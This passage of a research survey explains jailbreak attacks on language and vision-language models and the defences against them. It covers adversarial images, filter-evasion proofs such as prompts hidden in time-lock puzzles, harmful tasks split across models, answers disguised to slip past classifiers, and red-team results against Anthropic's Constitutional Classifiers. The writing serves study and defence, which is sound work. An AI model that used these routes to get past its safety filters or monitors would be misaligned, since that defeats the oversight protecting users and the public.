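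| Aim of the attack | Original image | Attack image | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model write one exact sentence | 0% | 99% | 13.5% |
| Make the model send the user's text to the attacker | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Make the model help with a harmful request | 4% | 92% | 82% |

The gap on harmful requests was only ten cases out of 100. It was much wider for the two aims that need exact wording, partly because the scoring was strict. The text attack often produced the target sentence followed by a few wrong tokens, which counted as a failure. When the aim was to send data out, it often got parts of the command right but did not fill in the user's text. Even so, a command with errors may not run, so the difference would matter in practice.

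The image attacks had limits too. When no pixel value could change by more than 2/255, they never produced the exact sentence, and help with harmful requests rose only to 8%. Covering a fixed square of 60 by 60 pixels, 7% of the image, was more effective and produced the exact sentence 95% of the time. Someone who controls one picture on a web page that an assistant sees as a screenshot is in a similar position.

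### The case for continuity as the cause

Pixel values are continuous, which can help an attacker in two ways. The search can follow the gradient in small steps, and an image can produce vectors that match no word in the vocabulary. Both would explain why image attacks did better than text attacks when each took up 32 tokens.

Chameleon, an open model from Meta, offers a more direct test because it turns each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list and reads them much as it reads words. The conversion rounds to the nearest entry on the list, which blocks the gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) replaced this step with a small network that approximates it smoothly, which let them attack the pixels as if the input were continuous.

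A single image made this way drew harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 requests not used in the search, compared with 50.0% for the best single attack text. With a separate attack for each request, images succeeded on about 71% and text on 63.8%. By the paper's estimate, an image took a little over a third as much computation as text, even though the image attack controlled 1,024 tokens and the text attack only 20.

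These results depend on leaving the smooth approximation in place while the model answers. Rando and colleagues also tested images made for individual requests with Chameleon's real conversion. For the type of approximation behind the 72.5% figure, success fell from 70.0% to 0%. For another type, it fell from 71.3% to 47.5%, which is below the result for text.

Images lost their advantage once the input became discrete again, which supports the idea that the advantage comes from continuity. This does not show that converting pictures to tokens is a good defence. The second type of attack image kept about two-thirds of its effect after rounding, so a better approximation might defeat Chameleon's conversion, just as better approximations defeated the image-classifier defences that blocked the gradient.

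### The case against

Text-only models are also vulnerable, so continuity is not the root of the problem. GCG, which searches over ordinary tokens, obtained help with 82% of harmful requests in Bailey and colleagues' test, which largely confirms the 2023 conjecture. Adversarial text developed on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, whose weights the attackers could not see, although other researchers have questioned how reliably such text transfers.

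More recent models are harder to break with text but not immune. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by applying four families of automated attack to 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but some succeeded.

The early image attacks may also have worked because the models' refusals were already weaker than those of the original chat models. Developers often build a model with vision by attaching an encoder to an existing chat model and training the combination further, which can undo some of the chat model's safety training. Bailey and colleagues suspected this when LLaVA helped with 4% of harmful requests that came with an unaltered picture.

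But lost safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models, some built on language models with safety training and some without. With access to the weights, they broke every model they attacked in fewer than 500 steps. Safety training made no clear difference to how long this took. An image that broke a model generally worked on many different harmful requests to it.

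The same images almost never worked on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the one the image was optimised against. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised one image against eight models at once, and repeated this with three different groups. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

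The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. The researchers started several models from the same weights and gave some of them additional training data. An image optimised against one of these models raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Training a model for longer weakened the effect, which had almost disappeared after three passes through the data instead of one. An image optimised against eight models closely related to the target worked nearly as well as one optimised against the target itself, but it failed when the target had gone through a separate first stage of training for the component that connects its vision encoder to its language model.

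Other experiments also found that adversarial images transfer poorly between models. Bailey and colleagues found no transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2, another open model, even when they optimised an image against two models together. In Rando and colleagues' tests, images made for Chameleon raised the success rate on a newer version of LLaVA only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while text made for Chameleon raised it to 41.3%. Qi and colleagues found that their images made other models more toxic, but much less so than the model they attacked directly. It is also easier to make a model's language more toxic than to get useful help with a harmful request.

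Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the size of the search space may explain why image attacks easily break one model but don't transfer to others. So many pictures can break any given model that the search quickly finds one, but that picture may depend on quirks of the model. Text offers far fewer options, so a successful text attack may be more likely to exploit something models share. The way a model feeds visual information into its language component also seems to matter.

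*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported attack images that transfer between models much better than earlier ones, so the failures of 2024 did not show that such attacks would always fail to transfer.

The continuity of image inputs therefore looks more like an aid to the attacker than the reason refusals fail. If the attacker has the weights or a close copy, continuity makes the search easier and gives finer control over the answer. The underlying weakness is that some inputs can override a learned tendency to refuse, and this is true of text as well.

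### Measurements on current commercial models

Most of these experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024. Published figures for current products usually come from different kinds of tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which evaluates seven models on text, images or both, calls existing safety evaluations fragmented because many cover only one type of input or a narrow class of attacks.

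OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of the three GPT-5.6 models on combinations of text and pictures that break the company's rules. The models avoided unsafe answers in 96.6% to 99.9% of cases. Sol, the largest, scored lowest on extremism, at 97.5%, or one failure in 40. The tests cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not weapons or cybercrime. OpenAI describes the inputs as disallowed requests and doesn't mention images optimised by search, so the scores are closer to a measure of average-case than worst-case safety.

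In the same card, OpenAI forecasts how often Sol will break content rules in everyday use, based on past ChatGPT conversations, but the sample leaves out conversations that combine different types of input. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the comparison covers jailbreaks in general and does not single out images or sound. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures in tests of Astra's own conduct does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and the same caution applies to tests with attack images.

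There is even less evidence on sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model in which a single network processes text, sound and images. The company had seen anecdotal signs that the model's safety behaviour became less reliable when recordings were poor, when there was background noise or echo, and when the model was interrupted while speaking. These effects occurred without an attacker optimising the audio. They suggest that the model's refusals depended partly on how a request sounded, and a deliberate search would exploit that dependence.

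OpenAI tests its 2026 GPT-Live voice models on difficult examples from real conversations. It transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and checks that response for safety. If the model works from the transcript, the test measures how it handles the words, so an attack that changes the sound but not the words would not affect the score.

### Defences trained on text

Attack images and attack text enter a model differently but are meant to elicit the same kind of answer, so a defence that acts on the model's internal activity might stop both. Rando and colleagues tested this with Circuit Breakers, a method that retrains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce harmful content. They used a version trained against text attacks only.

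The defense reduced the success rate of attacks that used a separate image for each request from 71.3% to 0% for one type and from 70.0% to 3.8% for the other. It reduced the success rate of text attacks from 63.8% to 10.0%. The single image that had worked on 72.5% of requests worked on between 6% and 10% when it was remade for the defended model.

These results are encouraging because a developer would not need to collect examples of every possible attack image. However, the defence often made the model produce gibberish, which the researchers had to filter out so that it would not count as a successful attack. They also optimised the images on the defended model but kept the same aim as before, so an attack designed around Circuit Breakers could do better.

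Filters that detect unnatural text offered no such protection. They measure how improbable a prompt's tokens are under the model, which can catch text attacks because the added tokens are often nonsense. On Chameleon, the attack images were slightly more probable than ordinary ones.

### Adversarial training and image cleaning

Training on adversarial examples is the main defence for image classifiers, but Qi and colleagues doubted that it would suit chat models. It takes too much computation for a network of that size, and most versions assume that the model picks from a fixed list of labels. It also protects only against small changes to an image, and a malicious user can make larger ones.

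Applying it only to the vision encoder would address the first two objections. The encoder is much smaller than the language model, and a developer could train it without labels to produce nearly the same vector for an image and a slightly altered copy. The third objection would remain, so a robust encoder would mainly help honest users whose assistants read images from strangers.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to alter each picture before the model processes it. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, discards fine detail to make the file smaller, and this can remove the precise pixel values an attack depends on. Bailey and colleagues tested JPEG compression and random noise against their images, which had not been designed to withstand either defence. Attacks that covered part of the picture and had to work at any position still worked under high levels of both. Those patches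 contained recognisable shapes and letters, which compression is designed to preserve.

Qi and colleagues tried a stronger form of cleaning that adds noise to a picture and then has an image generator reconstruct it. Against their unlimited attack, the share of toxic answers fell from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as the 34.8% for an ordinary picture. Against the subtlest attack, the share stayed close to 50% at two of the three noise levels they tried. Cleaning can at best restore the model's normal behaviour, so it does not stop the model from answering requests it would have answered anyway. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can also include it in the search for an adversarial image.

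### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI says this lets the models apply specific safety policies and better resist attempts to get around the rules, but it gives no figure to support the claim.

Reasoning before answering could plausibly help against adversarial images. The attack by Carlini and colleagues forced the first few words of a harmful answer, and the model then continued from them. A model that reasons first has many more steps to describe the picture, identify the request and recall the relevant policy. The attacker has to keep control throughout these steps or make the reasoning reach the wrong conclusion.

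An attacker with access to the weights could target the reasoning directly, and Bailey and colleagues showed that an image can have a lot of control over what a model writes. Longer reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive, including for the great majority of users, who intend no harm. The older experiments can't show how much longer reasoning protects against optimised images, because their models answered immediately, so this still needs to be measured.

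### Secret and published weights

Keeping the weights secret gives a developer some protection against attack images. Without the weights, an attacker must find an image by trial and error or make one on another model and hope it transfers. Trial and error takes many queries, which the developer can watch for. Transfer was very poor in 2024 but has since improved, so a developer should not assume that an image made on another model will fail.

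The protection is weaker for a company that builds its product on a published model, as many do. The company may keep its fine-tuning secret, but attackers can download the original model and train several similar versions. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with eight closely related models suggest that this could be almost as good as having the product's weights, unless the company changed the training substantially.

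A developer who publishes a model's weights has to assume that attackers can find an image that gets past the model's refusals. But a malicious user who has the weights hardly needs an image. On Chameleon, Rando and colleagues got harmful answers to 81.3% of requests by suppressing the internal signal associated with refusal, which was more than they got with any image.

The greater danger from images is to people who use a published model as an assistant and have no wish to disable its safeguards. An attacker can download the same weights, prepare an image in private and leave it where the assistant will read it. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer and makes no suspicious queries that anyone could notice beforehand. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so protection depends on whoever runs the assistant. They can clean incoming images and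 restrict what the assistant may do after reading them.

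## Proofs about the limits of prompt and output filters

The image attacks succeeded on particular models, so better training or a safety classifier that filters prompts or answers might still stop them. Three groups of researchers have tried to prove limits on these defenses. One proof concerns a model that training has made almost entirely harmless, and the other two concern filters. As with the theorems on high-dimensional images, the relevance of these proofs depends largely on whether real systems meet their assumptions.

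### Unlikely behaviour and long prompts

A model learns from many writers, some of whom behave badly. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore describe its probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt changes the weights, because the model favours whichever component was more likely to have written the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt s are

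$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose α is one in a million, and P₋ is ten times as likely as P₊ to generate each sentence of the attacker's prompt. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by ten. After six sentences the odds are about even, and after eight the bad component has 99% of the weight. The table gives the number of sentences needed to reach 99% for other starting weights, and for sentences that favour P₋ more strongly.

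| Starting weight of the bad component | Each sentence 10 times as likely under P₋ | Each sentence 100 times as likely under P₋ |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 5 | 3 |
| One in a million | 8 | 4 |
| One in a billion | 11 | 6 |
| One in a trillion | 14 | 7 |

In the middle column, training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only three more sentences.

The theorem gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that each new sentence from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average. For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

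$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

With α at one in a million, tenfold sentences and ε = 0.01, this comes to about nine sentences.

Common precautions make the attacker write a longer prompt but don't rule out a successful one. If the developer puts safety instructions before the conversation, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to their length. If the system generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term ln(n)/β, which adds two sentences for 100 answers in the tenfold case. In a conversation, the model's refusals strengthen the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total.

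Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, as a stand-in for P₋, and used text from the copy as prompts for the original. For the trait they call agreeableness, their fitted values predicted that the original would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which was close to the observed result. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

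The theorem applies only if the model has a component that keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before, and that remains distinguishable from the well-behaved component. A model that very occasionally produced a harmful sentence and then corrected itself would not qualify. An attacker who finds the prompt by sampling weapons instructions from a badly behaved copy of the model already has those instructions and gains little by jailbreaking the original. The score measures the behavior a sentence expresses, not whether technical advice in it is correct. The result is most convincing for attitudes and tone, which are what the experiments measured.

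### Harm that a filter cannot read from the text

A filter can look for fixed patterns, such as banned words, or try to judge meaning. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the second approach semantic censorship and gives two reasons why it cannot be perfect.

One proof uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and do damage only if the calculation finishes. A perfect malware filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all calculations. No filter can therefore always tell whether code is harmful.

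Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also does not rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it cannot verify, though such a filter would block many harmless programs. Still, decades of work on virus detection suggest that code written to evade detection is hard to judge in practice too.

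Their other argument covers texts of limited length. If a text is harmful, an encrypted version is just as harmful to a reader who has the key. Suppose the model can apply any reversible encoding that the user describes, and the filter does not know which decoding the user has. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts of at most n tokens and P the set that the filter permits. Then

$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

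so the filter must block everything or allow everything. The proof is by contradiction. If the filter permitted some texts and blocked others, some reversible encoding would turn a blocked text into a permitted one. The user might know how to reverse it, so the permitted text ought to be blocked as well.

This standard is very demanding. It would class a shopping list as harmful because somebody might have agreed that it stands for something else. In practice, the user usually has to describe the encoding to the model, so a filter that processes the whole conversation has access to that description and could block encoded answers altogether. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the description may be a program whose effect is only clear once it has run. They accept that a filter could restrict answers to a pre-approved list, but the model would then be much less useful.

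### Harmful tasks in permitted parts

Even a filter that judged every text correctly could miss a harmful task if the user split it into parts. Glukhov and colleagues use ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, as an example. Many of its functions also occur in ordinary software, so a user could request them in separate conversations and assemble the results. The user would need to know how the parts fit together, but may be able to learn that from the model too.

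*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes splitting a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that seldom refuses. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work, which the capable model can do, with easy but harmful work, which the weak model can do. The researchers tested this on 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. The table compares the results of five weak models with and without Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0% alone. The middle column gives each weak model's better result from either a single request or dividing the task and using the weak model for every part.

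| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Dividing the task did little without the stronger model. The gain ranged from 4 points with Llama 2 13B to 39 with Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large differences. Claude was not jailbroken in any of these cases, since it wrote only ordinary code.

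Jones and colleagues also automated the division of the task. The weak model proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the stronger model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. Together, the models produced harmful scripts and manipulative tweets more successfully than either did alone. This method doesn't need a person who understands the task well enough to divide it, which removes one of the obstacles in the ransomware example.

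Unlike the encoding theorem, these experiments demonstrate a method that needs only modest resources and gives usable results. A filter that checks one exchange at a time has nothing harmful to detect. A developer could look for suspicious patterns across an account, in line with Glukhov and colleagues' call for access controls and user monitoring. But if the weak model runs on the attacker's computer, the developer sees only the harmless part of the work.

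### Prompts hidden from a weaker filter

Filters usually need to use less compute than the model they protect, because they have to read all its traffic. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this difference. The filter in the proof can learn from the model's answers during training but cannot see the model's weights when deployed, and it must let ordinary prompts through with high probability. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there are a model and a source of prompts harmful to that model such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones.

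A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which means squaring r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this t times. Without p and q, no one knows how to skip steps or share them among many computers. The maker, who knows both primes, can first replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, solving the puzzle takes a billion squarings in a row, while making it takes about three thousand multiplications.

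In the proof, the attacker uses the puzzle's solution to encrypt a harmful request into bits that look random. A language model normally uses random bits to choose among likely next words. The attacker has one use the encrypted bits instead, so it writes an ordinary-looking prompt that contains the hidden request. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

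No ordinary chat model is known to do this. Ball and colleagues built the target model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They point out that seemingly artificial weaknesses have caused real losses before, as when an attacker took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a reason not to dismiss the result, but it does not make a chat model likely to learn to open such puzzles unprompted. An attacker could explain the procedure to a model that can run code, but the explanation would then be visible to the filter.

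Two variants of the theorem drop the requirement that the filter be weaker than the model. Every filter that runs in a feasible time fails if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or if the model alone holds the secret key that matches a public key. Such a model amounts to one with a back door, so these variants matter most to someone filtering a model they did not build and do not trust. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of only rejecting them. These filters also fail if a hidden watermark in the text could survive the rewriting.

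None of these results rules out a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The target model decrypts the request before acting on it, and the decrypted request is then part of its computation. In the main construction, the answer comes out in plain text, so an output filter could still catch it.

### Harm that appears only after the answer

Ball and colleagues prove a different theorem for output filters. For any harmless model, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The second model hides a harmful message in its choice of words, behind a puzzle that would take any such filter too long to solve. Harm is measured after the puzzle is solved, so the measure includes the hidden message. This represents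 the outside world, where the consequences of an answer become clear only once somebody acts on it.

Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem concerns harm that is hard to recognise. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. The theorem is much less relevant to a person who wants instructions for a weapon. Like the filter, that person could not solve the puzzle, and a good filter may be able to recognise instructions that the person can follow. A shared code would get around this, as in the encoding argument, but the user and the model would have to agree on it first.

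The paper concludes that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. Its theorems support a narrower claim, that no filter of the kinds described can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. They do not show how often a filter will fail in practice, which only tests on real systems can measure.

### The assumptions after the discoveries of late 2026

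Wolf and colleagues rely only on probability theory, and Rice's theorem needs no unproved assumption. The filtering theorems, however, assume that certain calculations are hard, and AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard calculations in the autumn of 2026.

None of the filtering theorems assumes the exponential time hypothesis, so they still hold even though OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October. The hypothesis said that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the new running time is lower than the hypothesis allowed but still grows faster than any polynomial. A proof that P equals NP would affect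 the theorems far more if it gave a practical algorithm, because that algorithm would break nearly all the cryptography they use. Whether P equals NP is still open, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow does not expect AI to settle it soon.

The time-lock puzzle is more vulnerable. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were not among them. If the weaknesses make it possible to factor large numbers quickly, the 1996 puzzle fails, because anyone who finds p and q can use the maker's shortcut. A large quantum computer would also break the puzzle.

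Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles from learning with errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Anthropic published new findings about lattices on 30 November. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack applies to certain structured lattices but does not weaken unstructured ones, and that it needs a quantum computer of astronomical size. Goldwasser co-wrote the filtering paper and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. If this assessment is right, a lattice puzzle could replace the 1996 puzzle that the published construction uses.

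The version with a shared secret key is the least likely to fail. For a single hidden prompt, it needs no cryptographic assumption, because a random key as long as the message gives perfect secrecy. For many prompts, it assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cook (2026) argues in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that secret-key ciphers and hash functions have less mathematical structure to exploit than RSA or lattice methods, and that few people expect a mathematical discovery to break them. If the 1996 puzzle did fail, one proof that a reliable filter is impossible would no longer hold, but developers would not gain such a filter as a result.

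### Misaligned goals or imperfect robustness

Researchers also disagree about what jailbreaks reveal about the model itself. The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that they show inner misalignment, meaning that a model has learned a different aim from the one its training was meant to teach. Developers clearly wanted models to refuse to help with serious harm, and had strong commercial reasons to succeed. The models also seem to know that such help is wrong. Yet simple changes, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense, have repeatedly got past refusals. The essay concludes that training taught narrow habits that match the rule against such help only in familiar situations. If so, this is evidence against the view that capable models will pick up human values easily, because this rule should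 be among the easiest to learn.

One reply is that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, and that the useful question is how good it has to be. Another is that a language model can play many characters, and a jailbreak may replace the helpful assistant with a different one without changing the assistant's own values. The essay's answer is that the whole model has to be safe. A third view is that the assistant is sometimes gullible and accepts a false story in which helping would be right, much as an honest person can fall for a fraud. This cannot explain attacks made of meaningless text, because they contain no story.

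The participants also disputed the theorem by Wolf and colleagues. One cited it as proof that a prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, then reread the paper and withdrew the claim. Another objected that the existence of a harmful input does not make defence hopeless. A password is also an input that opens a system, and it protects the system as long as it is too hard to find. The practical record is less reassuring, since people have found many jailbreaks without an exhaustive search.

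Vulnerability to optimised inputs is weak evidence about a model's goals. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and nobody attributes it to a goal when AlexNet mislabels a photograph as an ostrich. The simple rewordings are better evidence for the essay's view, because they keep the meaning of the request and a model that had learned the rule should still apply it. Even so, the model may have learned refusal incompletely rather than be pursuing some other aim.

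The disagreement matters most for models that no one is attacking. If safety training tends to produce narrow habits, an agent may misbehave in an unfamiliar situation without being tricked, and filters for malicious users would not be designed to detect that. If jailbreaks instead work mainly by deceiving the model, the danger comes from people who try to do so, and making that harder is a reasonable goal.

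## Constitutional Classifiers: monitoring what the model writes

The most detailed evidence on how often filters fail in practice comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both what users send and what the model writes. Screening answers has an advantage over screening prompts, because a harmful answer has to reach the attacker in a usable form, whereas the prompt that triggers it can be a story, a string of meaningless text or an altered picture. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs the right substances, quantities and steps, and a classifier can look for these no matter what prompt produced them.

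The attacker also needs many good answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert significant uplift only if its help is detailed, reliable and available for the great majority of the steps in a process. They illustrate this with a simple model in which every step has to succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, each step has a 95% chance of success, and with half the detail it has a 50% chance. The best tester of their guarded system got full detail on six questions out of ten. If the other four gave partial help, the average chance per step is

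$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

For a ten-step process, the chance of completing every step falls from 60% to 7%. For a 50-step process, it falls from 8% to about two in a million. People can retry failed steps in a real project, so these figures are not estimates of actual risk, but they explain why Anthropic worries more about a universal jailbreak than about an occasional leak.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

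Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled examples generated from a constitution, a list of plain-English rules describing forbidden and permitted content. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with making or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits topics such as school chemistry and the safe handling of household products. Without the permitted topics, the classifier would block too many harmless requests.

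A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. An automated attacker adds new jailbreaks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting all improved detection.

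### Stopping an answer partway through

The 2025 system used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier checked the prompt for forbidden requests and for attempts to agree on a code that would disguise the answer. The output classifier read only the answer. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

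The system cannot resume an answer once it has stopped it, so one high estimate is enough to decide the outcome. The training reflects this by scoring each position t with the highest estimate so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here z is the classifier's raw score after token τ, and σ converts it into a probability. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore started by training on each token's separate estimate and gradually shifted to the maximum.

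A classifier of this kind could recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. In a test, the system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks. In 1.17% of all attacks, the output classifier stopped the answer only after the visible part had become harmful.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each safeguard contributed, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. The classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than refusal training did, but most of that reduction came from the input classifier.

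### Tests of the 2025 system

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack ("red-team") a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

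None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. The best reports relied mainly on weaknesses in the automatic grading. Some used questions reworded to seem harmless, and others used very long answers that scored points because of their length.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's consumer site, too much for a product. The much lower figures of 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7% more computing come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. In automated tests, that version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The rise in refusals, about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

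In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For the first five days, nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions. Four participants then succeeded, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

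### Split requests and disguised answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, spread them through a longer text and have the model put them together. The input classifier may then fail to block the prompt. An attacker can also make the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. An output classifier that doesn't process the prompt cannot identify what those words stand for.

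The researchers addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the exchange as the answer appears. A substituted word is easier to interpret beside the text that explains it, and a split request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. The researchers did not need a new training method, because their existing input classifier worked well on the whole exchange.

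A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query was about half as high with the exchange classifier.

These counts are too small to establish whether the exchange classifier is more robust. It received about a quarter of all the queries, so even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 25% chance of it having two or fewer of the 15 discoveries. The time testers needed also suggests an improvement. They found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

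The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The next version used less compute by running a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can make the first stage very sensitive. The first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read every exchange.

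In the bounty programme, testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do for the reward offered, which was at most $35,000 here, so a determined group with more resources may do better.

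### Probes on the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then has no further need for most of them. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

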